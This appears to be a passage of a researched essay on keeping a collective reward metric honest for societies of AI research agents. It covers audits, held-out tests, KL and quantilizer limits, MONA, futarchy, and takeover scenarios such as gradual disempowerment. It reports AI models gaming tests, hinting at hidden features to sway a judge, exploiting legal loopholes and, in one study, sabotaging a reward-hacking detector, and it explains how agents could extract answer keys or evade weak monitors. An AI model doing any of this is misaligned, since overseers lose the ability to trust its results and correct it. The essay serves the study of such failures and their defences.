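The study covers only two papers and has no comparison with human researchers given the same six days. The graders knew that an AI had written what they read, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. The team discloses that some members were already known for doubting that AI will soon automate its own development. However, repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced most of the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models and acknowledge that nobody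 knows how much progress in AI depends on open-ended questions like these.

### Counting manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written. The published accounts don't suggest that OpenAI rewarded the model for the number it wrote. But the release shows what a manager could learn about so much research from a count like the company's Friday total.

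OpenAI's 722 manuscripts concern 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), so counting manuscripts rather than problems nearly doubles the total. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. OpenAI says it found the faults in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a report that outside experts detected the error behind the withdrawals.

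The count also leaves out failures. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

Mathematics has an advantage over most sciences because a computer can check a proof written in a language such as Lean. About 42% of the main results had such a proof, according to the repository. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without a Lean proof.

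Experts have to check the rest by reading. The average result took the model the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning, but if a specialist needed a week to check each manuscript, all 722 would take one person nearly fourteen years. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the solution to one of his favourite problems.

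Other mathematicians were enthusiastic. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. If even a tenth of the manuscripts contain correct and important results, that would be a remarkable amount of mathematics, but nobody can tell from the number 722 whether that many do.

### What a formal check establishes

A Lean proof shows that a precise statement follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to confirm that the statement is the one people care about. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hansen thinks the Lean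 version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

A similar dispute followed OpenAI's claim in October to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. The physicists OpenAI had asked to review the proof later released its Lean code. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit argues that the code proves a weak form of existence that the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes. If he is right, OpenAI's claim could be unjustified even if the proof has no errors.

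Lean also doesn't check who had an idea first. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier release, came with a Lean proof for every result. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. So a manager who counted only formally checked results would have a much better number than 722, but would still need mathematicians to judge which results were new and important.

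### Which problems suit a shared score

The agents did well when the score closely measured what people wanted. Someone who wants to train a model faster can measure the training time, so a method that scores well is unlikely to be useless. In the projects that Kirgis and colleagues set, part of the work was deciding what evidence would answer the question, and no one could have designed a score for that without first doing much of the research.

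Fast feedback also matters. A training run took under two hours in the weak-to-strong experiment and about half an hour in the August study, so the agents had time for many failed attempts. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an AI has worked for days, because each attempt would take much longer to score.

The score also has to cover the conditions in which people will use the result. Methods optimised on several benchmarks also worked on a hidden one, while methods optimised on a single benchmark did not. Someone must also be able to check the winning results. Wen and colleagues needed far less time to understand and verify their agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. For many of the 722 manuscripts, checking the work seems to take longer than coming up with it would have.

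The company could therefore improve G for part of its hundred researchers' work by scoring them on how cheaply a new method trains models of several sizes, rather than on the number of accepted findings. That score would suit the search for cheaper training, but not the choice of what to study next.

This boundary could move. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments may make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying. It also hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could be used to train AI judges for vaguer problems. Kirgis and colleagues found weak evidence for such judges, because their AI reviewers mostly rejected the drafts that the human experts rejected. But both finished papers were bad, so a judge that rejected everything would have done just as well. Researchers would have to test an AI reviewer on good papers too to find out whether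 it could serve as a score.

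## What keeps a collective metric honest?

Anthropic's researchers tried to make the tests in their experiments hard to game, but the agents still found ways around them. A company that rewards its agents for G can respond by measuring G more carefully, combining it with other measures, optimising for it less aggressively, or letting people bet on which policies will raise it. None of these stops every kind of gaming, and most reduce output.

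### Held-out tests wear out

A held-out test uses material that the agents could not see or query while they worked. If they can query it, the answers leak. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and a server returns the exact number of right answers. An agent submits guesses, then changes one answer at a time. If the score rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. After 101 submissions the agent has the whole answer key without having learned anything more about the subject.

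A test can also become unreliable through reuse, even when nobody intends to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example had 10,000 measurements and a random label, so no method could be more than 50% accurate on new examples. The analyst kept the measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and built a predictor from the 500 strongest. Its accuracy on the held-out examples was over 63% because the analyst had already used those examples to choose the measurements.

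Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that answers queries about the held-out data. If a method's training and held-out scores are close, the program returns only the training score, so the analyst learns little about the held-out set. If the scores differ by more than a threshold, about 4 percentage points in the simulation, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. When 20 of the measurements did carry information about the label, the analyst still found a good predictor.

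Dwork and colleagues also limit how much feedback can weaken a test's guarantee. If agents have received k bits of information about the test, the chance of a misleading result grows by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. On a test of 1,000 questions, before any feedback, the chance that a method's score is off by more than 8.5 percentage points is at most about one in a million. After ten pass-or-fail answers, the bound is about one in a thousand. After twenty, it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, although the test may still work in practice.

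These guarantees protect only against luck in the choice of questions. Anthropic's agents also exploited giveaway patterns that appeared in data from another source, and careful handling of queries doesn't remove such patterns.

### A measurer with no stake in the result

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. The trial changed several things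 at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the auditors' independence alone.

The company could similarly give its automated reviewer a budget that doesn't depend on how many findings it accepts. It should probably also choose a reviewer with different weights from the researchers', since copies may make the same mistakes. But independence doesn't improve a poor measure, as the trial with Kenyan teachers showed.

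### Random audits

Checking every finding would be expensive, so the company might check a random sample and penalise agents for findings they made up. Suppose an agent can invent four findings in the time it takes to produce an honest one. The company audits each finding with probability p, and an audit always exposes an invention. The agent then loses the finding and pays a penalty. Honest work earns more if

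4 × [(1 − p) − p × penalty] < 1

If the company audits 5% of findings, the penalty has to exceed 14 findings, and if it audits 1%, 74. If audits expose only half of the inventions, the penalty at a 5% audit rate has to exceed 29. Without any penalty beyond losing the finding, the company would have to audit more than 75% of findings.

A larger penalty can therefore replace more frequent audits when agents learn from their average reward, but not when the company copies the teams with the highest scores. If the company audits 1% of findings, a team that invents ten escapes detection 90% of the time and then outscores honest teams, however severe the penalty. The company would have to audit about 21% of findings to catch such a team nine times out of ten.

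Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) tested audits on more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points. Olken measured the missing spending by having engineers estimate what each road had actually cost. But the audited villages also gave more of the jobs to relatives of project officials, favouritism that auditors found harder to detect.

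AI agents may learn to avoid detection when they are trained against a weak monitor. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares such training to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. If the company subtracts a penalty whenever an audit catches an invented table, training makes inventions less likely, but it also favours inventions that the audits miss. The company can avoid this by keeping some audits out of the reward and using them only to decide whether to stop or repair the system.

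### Secret and changing metrics

English hospitals could bring in extra staff for the government's measurement week because they knew the dates in advance. A random week would have made that much harder. The company could likewise use new test problems each week, or keep one test secret.

Agents can adapt to a secret test even if they never see it. If the company uses the test each week to pick the best of 32 teams and copies that team, each choice reveals up to five bits about the test. In the example with 1,000 questions, the guarantee would be gone after four weeks. A secret test therefore lasts longest if the company uses it only to check the system, not to select teams.

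The company might also keep secret which kind of work it will reward. Suppose an agent divides ten hours between new findings and checking, and a coin toss afterwards decides which counts. If the reward is one point per hour, the expected reward is 5 however the agent divides its time, so it has no reason to do both. If the reward is the square root of the hours, an even split earns about 2.2 on average, while spending all ten hours on one task earns about 1.6. So for an agent trained on average reward, secrecy produces balance only if the reward for each task grows more slowly as the agent does more of it.

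Changing the metric makes it harder to compare one month with the next. It also weakens the useful part of the signal, because agents can't learn to do what the company wants if they don't know what that is.

### The minimum of two tests

In the earlier example, the company picked the best of 1,000 methods, and one submission in a thousand triggered a scoring bug worth at least 100 points. If the company adds a second test with an independent error and its own equally rare bug, it can rank the methods by the sum of the two scores or by the lower one.

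| Score | Winner's V without bugs | Chance that a bug decides | Winner's V with bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 2.3 | 63% | 0.8 |
| Sum of two tests | 2.6 | 86% | 0.4 |
| Minimum of two tests | 2.6 | 0.1% | 2.6 |

Without bugs, the second test helps about equally whether we use the sum or the minimum of the two scores, because it averages out some of the luck. With bugs, the sum is worse than a single test, because a submission can win by triggering a bug in either test. The minimum rises by 100 points only if a submission triggers both bugs, which happens to one in a million.

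This advantage depends on the two tests failing separately. If half of the submissions that trigger one bug also trigger the other, the chance that a bug decides the winner rises from 0.1% to 39%, and the winner's V falls to 1.6. Two AI reviewers that run on the same weights could easily share such a weakness. An agent that looks for bugs can also find one in each test. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites research in which combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it.

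The minimum also doesn't account for work that neither test measures, and it requires the tests to have comparable scales. If one test always scores about 20 points lower than the other, the minimum is always that test's score. Using the minimum also means rejecting more good methods than using either test alone. If each test wrongly rejects 20% of good methods, and their errors are independent, a company that requires methods to pass both tests will reject 36% of the good ones.

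Limits on separate measures have a similar weakness. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robots. A model proposed up to 75 movements at a time, and a second simulator with deliberate errors predicted how safe and useful each would be. When the robots chose by a weighted sum of these predictions, they could pick a movement with a predicted safety violation if it made enough progress on the task.

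Khattar and colleagues then applied a hard limit that excluded every movement with a predicted violation. This prevented the robots from trading safety for progress, but unsafe movements still got through when the prediction was wrong. The more candidates the robots compared, the more often they found movements that only looked safe. When the predicted positions of objects contained errors, the robots chose 95 such movements with five candidates and 161 with 75.

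### Staying close to a trusted policy

Instead of improving the measure, a designer can restrict how far training moves the agents from a policy that already behaves acceptably. The usual method in chatbot training subtracts a penalty from the reward:

reward = G − λ × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(new probability / trusted probability) over the actions the new policy takes. If the new policy always takes an action that the trusted policy takes half the time, KL is log 2, or about 0.7. If the trusted policy takes that action once in a thousand times, KL is about 6.9. λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a trick that rare has to raise G by more than 6.9 to be worth adopting.

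In *Correlated Proxies*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues recommend two changes. The first is to replace KL with the square root of the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. This gives 1 and about 32 for the two actions above, so it penalises rare behaviour much more heavily. The second is to compare occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there, instead of actions alone. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the trusted one at each step, but over time the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

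The table shows the true reward under each method, where higher is better. The first and third rows are in thousands.

| Task | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on V itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
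| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, optimising the proxy made every system worse than the trusted policy it started from. The occupancy penalty gave the best result in each row, though its lead on the chatbot task is within the variation between runs. Penalties on actions and on occupancy are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer but differ for an agent that works over many steps, which makes the result more relevant to research agents. However, the team chose the best penalty strength for each method using the true reward, which a company usually can't measure so easily.

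They also proved a guarantee. If G and V have a correlation of r under the trusted policy, then

gain in V / σ_V ≥ (1/r) × [gain in G / σ_G − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where σ_V and σ_G are the standard deviations of the two rewards under that policy. With r = 0.9 and a χ² of 1, a gain of two standard deviations in G guarantees a gain of at least 1.7 in V. With a χ² of 25, the same gain in G guarantees nothing. The company could estimate r by having engineers rate a sample of ordinary findings, which makes this one of the more practical results about proxies.

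A KL penalty that looks strict for one agent may still let the group change a good deal. If a hundred agents act independently and each has a KL divergence of 0.01 from its trusted policy, the group's divergence is 1. The penalty also discourages great discoveries along with tricks that game the metric, because both are rare under a trusted policy.

### Selecting less sharply

A company that generates many candidates can limit optimisation by comparing fewer of them. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment with 25% noise in the labels that recorded which answer was better. Quality fell when the system picked the best of more than 16 answers.

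*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under its assumptions, true quality has at most one turning point as the number of candidates grows. If quality rises and then falls, a single number of candidates is best. The paper's method finds that number, but it needs some answers whose true quality is known.

Another option is to keep all the candidates and choose among the high scorers partly at random. Khattar and colleagues tried this with 75 candidates. When the simulator made the robot arm respond too weakly, this raised the share of tasks that robots completed safely from 48.7% to 53.0%. It helped less with errors in the positions of objects, and no single amount of randomness was best for every error.

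Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a version with a guarantee, the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) uses the example of a system that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash to illustrate the problem. A quantilizer uses G to rank the actions a trusted policy might take, then picks one at random from the top fraction q, such as the top 10%, in proportion to the trusted policy's probabilities.

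No action then becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the trusted policy. Suppose each action has a hidden cost that is never negative. Since each probability grows by a factor of at most 1/q,

expected hidden cost ≤ (expected hidden cost of the trusted policy) / q

If the trusted policy causes 0.01 of hidden damage on average, a quantilizer with q = 10% causes at most 0.1. A maximiser has no such bound, because it may always choose the one action with enormous damage. Taylor proved that if nothing else is known about the hidden damage, no strategy with the same expected G has a better guarantee.

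In the example with one scoring bug, the company picked the best of 10,000 methods and got one with a V of 0. If it instead picks at random from the top 1% (q = 1%), a tenth of those methods have triggered the bug, and the expected V is about 1.7. With q = 0.1%, nearly all the methods in the top group have triggered the bug, so the expected V falls to about 0. The company therefore needs to know roughly how common bad actions are to choose q.

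*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks by training them on the best-scoring human demonstrations. In all three, they beat agents that maximised the proxy. But they clearly beat imitation of all the demonstrations only in the hopping-robot task, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The guarantee also fails if the trusted policy already does harm, and it weakens quickly when many agents quantilize separately. With a hundred agents and q = 10%, a joint plan could become up to 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely as under the trusted policy. To avoid this, a designer would have to apply the method to the group's plan as a whole.

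### Short-sighted training with approval

MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", targets tricks that take more than one step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, its reward is

reward = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look good to the overseer in advance.

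Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The model first wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. An AI judge rewarded tests for being correct, without checking whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, because they made the second step's reward easier to earn. With MONA, it passed fewer of its own tests but did better on a separate set of thorough ones. Both methods used the same rewards. The experiment had only two steps, and the team had prompted the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

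MONA doesn't prevent tricks that need only one step, such as writing the expected test results into the code instead of computing them. It also fails if the approval depends on what actually happens.

In another test, the model rewrote loan applications to omit the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loans. The data made nationality useful for predicting the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary. MONA prevented this, but the hints returned when the approval came from letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task. The copy responded to the tone, so the model could raise its reward by influencing the copy. In a society of agents, one agent's reward often depends on what another does with its work, so designers would have to watch for agents influencing each other in this way.

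An overseer who can't judge the model's plans might use a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this could reintroduce the trick. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why.

### Futarchy

The economist Robin Hanson proposes using prediction markets to choose policies. Under this system, called futarchy, voters decide what to measure and speculators bet on which policies would raise it. Hanson said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy combines people's values and their information, and that he wants to replace only the way it handles information.

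Suppose the company is considering stricter rules for its reviewer. In one market, traders bet on what next year's G will be if the company adopts the rules, and in another, they bet on what it will be if the company doesn't. The company cancels the bets in the market whose condition isn't met. If traders expect 360 findings a week with the rules and 340 without them, the company adopts the rules.

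These prices may not measure the effect of the rules. Suppose the rules make no difference, and G will be 400 if a new model arrives on time and 300 if it is late. The managers know which will happen and adopt the rules only if the model is on time. Traders who expect this will price G at 400 with the rules and 300 without, so useless rules seem to add 100 findings. Hanson proposes letting insiders trade and making the decision from the prices at a fixed time, so that it doesn't depend on information the prices lack. He has also suggested deciding some cases at random. That removes the bias if trades count only in those cases, but if they make up 5% of all cases, traders have a twentieth as much to gain from good research.

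Someone who profits from a policy might also bet heavily to make it look good. Hanson replies that this gives better-informed traders more money to win, so they correct the price. In a laboratory market that he, Ryan Oprea and David Porter reported on in 2006, some traders had a reason to push the price up, but prices were no less accurate because the other traders allowed for it. The argument is weaker for a market with few traders, or one where most traders are copies of one model and make the same mistakes.

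The most serious objection to a collective metric is that G may be wrong. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) proposes futarchy, in which elected representatives oversee the measurement of national welfare after the fact. Hanson argues that people who recommend policies because regressions suggest they will raise GDP should accept similar advice from a market. That is a fair reply to someone who objects only to the betting, but it doesn't address flaws in the metric. A minister can ignore a regression if a policy would poison a river, while futarchy takes the river into account only if the welfare measure includes it. Bets also give traders a reason to corrupt the measurement, so futarchy needs an independent measurer and audits as much as any other scheme does.

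### What each remedy costs

The costs below come from the worked examples and experiments above, so they show rough sizes and aren't directly comparable.

| Remedy | Cost in output | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholdout | Half of the data set aside; scores off by up to 4 points | Simulated data; groups of Claude agents had a simpler hidden test |
| Random audits of 5% of findings | 17 checks for every 340 findings | Road projects; an AI monitor checked groups of Claude agents |
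| Minimum of two tests | Twice the testing; 36% of good methods lost if each test wrongly rejects 20% | Groups of Claude agents had a similar score, the geometric mean |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | 14% to 89% of the possible gain over the trusted policy | Three simulations and a chatbot |
| Quantilizer, top 1% | V of 1.9 instead of 2.7 when there is no bug | Simulated games and robots |
| MONA | Good strategies that the overseer can't foresee | One language model, two steps at a time |
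| Futarchy | Traders' time, and a delay until someone measures G | Mostly a proposal for human institutions |

The 14% is for glucose control and the 89% is for pandemic policy. Both are relative to training on V itself, which a company can't do if it can't measure V. Compared with training on the proxy without a penalty, the occupancy penalty caused no loss and prevented a large one.

MONA could hurt performance when the measure is good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo won a game partly through a move that experts first took for a mistake, and Farquhar and colleagues think a system trained with MONA would rarely find such a move. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because people can still mostly detect and correct those systems' tricks. They advise closer monitoring first.

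It therefore makes sense for the company with its hundred researchers to start with audits and a second, independent test, because these leave the agents free to find unexpected methods. If audits show that V has stopped rising while G still grows, the company loses much less by giving up some of that freedom.

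## Could a society that meets its target still be dangerous?

Even if the company's agents pass every audit and the count of accepted findings rises each week, the society could still do harm that these checks would miss. Something nobody measures may be lost while the count rises. Training the agents on the count may change how they behave in other work. The hundred agents might also come to act as one agent whose goal is G, even if none of them has that goal.

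The evidence for these worries is uneven. Experiments have shown that a flawed score can change how a language model behaves in other situations. The worry about groups that act as one agent rests on a mathematical criterion and a simulation with voters, but no one has tested it on a society of language models. The worry about hidden losses across a whole society rests on arguments and analogies.

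### Getting what we can measure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known version of that argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). A campaign trying to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can test a hundred messages and keep whatever works. It is harder to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources.

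Institutions already favour goals that are easy to measure. Christiano expects machine learning to increase the advantage of these goals, because it can try far more strategies than people can. In the future he describes, companies eventually make their profits by manipulating customers and regulators, and police forces create a false sense of security. Investors' shares keep rising in value, but their advisers mislead them about what their money achieves. People do get richer for a while, so even well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong.

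Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or AI system is the cause. In one of them, companies automate their management and then the rest of their work. The most automated companies are the fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another, forming a "production web" that no longer needs anything from companies outside it. The web gradually uses up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch blames competitive pressure to produce. If one company slows down, others take its place, so it hardly matters which company does which part of the work.

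GDP could keep rising while households get less, because it counts new machines as final goods, just like bread. Suppose an economy produces 70 for households and 30 in new machines and factories. If it later produces 50 for households and 150 in new machines and factories, GDP has doubled while households get 29% less.

But an automated company whose AI served its shareholders faithfully could be just as efficient, and the shareholders could spend its profits on whatever they wanted. The production web would therefore harm shareholders only if they lost control of their companies, or if competition forced the companies to reinvest nearly everything. It is unclear how strongly competition would push companies to do this. People who own no shares would be in a weaker position, since they would depend on taxes and transfers.

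*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to states and culture. Companies and governments have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave ordinary people some bargaining power. If AI can do the work, that power disappears. The effects can reinforce one another, for example when companies use their new wealth to influence laws. As in Christiano's story of bad measures, no AI system has to seek power for this to happen. People would still have votes and property rights, but nobody knows how well these would hold up without economic bargaining power. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes are only a partial precedent.

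### Would people correct the measures?

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* answers Christiano with a story about George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, a fast method for solving optimisation problems. Dantzig used it to plan his diet and told his wife to serve whatever the computer recommended. The first diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet. The objective was badly wrong but did no harm, because anyone could see the problem.

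Other institutions have corrected themselves. China gave GDP less weight in promotions, Amazon closed its token leaderboard, and OpenAI stopped recommending two benchmarks with faulty tests. In each case, though, people could find the fault without relying on the measure.

Christiano expects such corrections to work only for a while. As the system becomes more complex, people will need AI to make them, and they will have to train that AI on something measurable too. The company would reach this point when its engineers could no longer follow the findings. It could train AI auditors, but if it rewarded them for satisfying the engineers, the auditors might learn to reassure engineers who can't tell a sound finding from a false one.

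This dispute is about what share of the gap between G and V people can remove. Suppose optimisation adds 10 points to the gap each year, and people then remove a fixed share of the whole gap. The gap left after each correction settles at 10 points if they remove half, and at 90 if they remove a tenth. Christiano in effect argues that the share falls towards zero as the work becomes harder to understand, in which case the gap never settles. But AI might also raise the share, because people could use it to reason better and to check other AI systems.

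Competition helps when customers notice a company manipulating them and can switch to another. But it can also make matters worse. *Distributional AGI Safety* points out that agents with thorough safety checks cost more and work more slowly, so they may lose business to agents without them.

Legislators are often slow to close loopholes. The main US law on generic drugs dates from 1984. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Congress closed one gap in the law in 2003 and that the Supreme Court opened another practice to antitrust challenges in 2013. Bills against further practices had still not passed in 2026.

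Christiano also doubts that people could always undo their mistakes. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he argued that a collective system much more powerful than humans could stop them from rolling it back. By then, almost everyone who does anything in the world, including AI systems, would oppose the attempt.

Carl Shulman disagreed with part of this picture in comments on *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought a half-failed world would be unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and reverse most of the damage, while people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose almost all control over the future. In the same exchange, Christiano acknowledged that the slow phase might last only about a year. He also wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so his story describes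 what he thinks failure would look like rather than predicting that it will happen.

### What a flawed score does to the agents

*What failure looks like* separately argues that training might produce agents that seek influence for themselves. Doing well in training is a good way to gain influence, so such an agent would also score well, and its score wouldn't distinguish it from an agent that wants what its designers want. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking agents. Influence is useful for many different goals, which is a reason to expect them. But training changes an agent gradually, so the agent might acquire roughly the right goal before it can seek influence effectively.

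Anthropic has more direct evidence that a flawed score can change an agent. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that they knew were vulnerable to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to its score, giving misleading accounts of its goals and cooperating with people who had harmful plans. When the researchers had it work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the tool in 12% of attempts.

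Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. It still cheated almost every time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. One explanation is that cheating teaches a model to break rules in general only if the cheating goes against its instructions.

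The researchers made cheating easy to learn, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect. It also involved single agents, not a society. Still, it suggests that if the company's agents learn to exploit a gap in the automated reviewer, they might start to undermine the audits as well as inflate the count. If all hundred agents share weights, they would all change together.

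### Loopholes in laws and regulations

Liu and colleagues asked whether models trained on a score also learn to exploit gaps in society's rules. They built 72 simulated settings in fields such as finance, healthcare and immigration. For 32 of them, they took real rules that people had once exploited and removed the later amendments. Another 20 contained loopholes the researchers had planted, and the remaining 20 moved those loopholes into invented worlds.

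The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules and the scoring criteria and wrote a plan. A second language model worked out the plan's consequences and scored them. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it. Later plans that broke an added rule received no reward, and the others received more if they scored better than rival plans. The model was never instructed to look for loopholes.

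The table shows what share of the known loopholes each method found. All the methods had the same number of attempts, but only reinforcement learning changed the model's weights.

| Method | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Many independent attempts | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting with the added rules | 43% | 46% | 51% |
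| Evolutionary search | 53% | 52% | 59% |

Reinforcement learning did best on the real rules, where 91% of its strategies matched a known loophole. But the untrained model found more than half of those loopholes by making many attempts, so it already had much of the ability before training. Some of that ability may be memory of news reports and policy documents that describe the real loopholes. Memory is less useful in the invented worlds, where training did worse than independent attempts.

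Another result is better evidence that the model learned something general from training. The best saved version of the model trained on the real rules scored more than 15 percentage points higher on each of the other two sets of rules than a model trained directly on that set. Part of that lead may be luck, because it was measured using the best of several saved versions.

Common safeguards did little. The model often refused a direct request for loopholes but almost never refused to maximise a score. When asked to review the strategies it had found, it flagged only 37% as exploitative. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first discovery but hardly changed how many loopholes the model eventually found. A KL penalty made little difference in a test on three sets of rules. In longer runs, the model also found new versions of old strategies, because many of the added rules banned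 a strategy's wording but not its mechanism.

Four other models found 46% to 52% of the real loopholes, so the result doesn't depend on one model. But the experiment was a simulation in which a language model predicted the consequences of every plan, and no real regulator could investigate or sue. A language model also decided whether a strategy matched a known loophole, although it agreed with human judges in 93 of 100 cases. The set-up pushed the model hard towards loopholes, because it banned each one that worked and rewarded whatever came next. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence for a mechanism, not as an estimate of real damage.

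They also suggest that governments could use the method to test a rule before it takes effect, with human experts checking the results. The company could test its scoring rules the same way before training a hundred agents on them.

### When a group acts as one agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a criterion for when a group counts as a single agent. The criterion concerns the group's behaviour and doesn't require its members to share intentions. It compares a detailed model of the members, each with its own goal, to a simpler model in which one agent makes all the choices to maximise a single goal. The group is a collective agent if the simpler model predicts the same behaviour as the detailed one, even after someone changes the circumstances. The test includes changed circumstances because almost any behaviour fits some goal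 after the fact.

Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is an actor and a critic. The critic tries to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses whichever action the critic rates highest. Neither tries to maximise the reward itself. Suppose action X brings a reward 30% of the time and action Y 60% of the time. An accurate critic rates Y higher, so the actor chooses Y. If someone changes the task so that X brings a reward 80% of the time, the critic's ratings change and the actor switches to X. A single agent that maximised the reward would make the same choices. They prove that the model of the pair matches the model of the single agent in this one-step case.

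The company could create such a pair by accident. It might reward a forecaster only for predicting which findings the reviewer will accept, and have another agent write whatever the forecaster rates highest. Together they would maximise the count, although neither has that goal.

Giving every agent the same goal, however, doesn't guarantee that the group acts as one. In the earlier file format example, both agents kept the old format even though each was rewarded with the whole of G. A single agent in charge of both choices would always pick the new format, so the pair is not a collective agent. If each agent assumed that the other would make the same choice it did, both would pick the new format and the pair would meet the criterion. Copies of one language model might find it easier to reason this way, though that is a conjecture.

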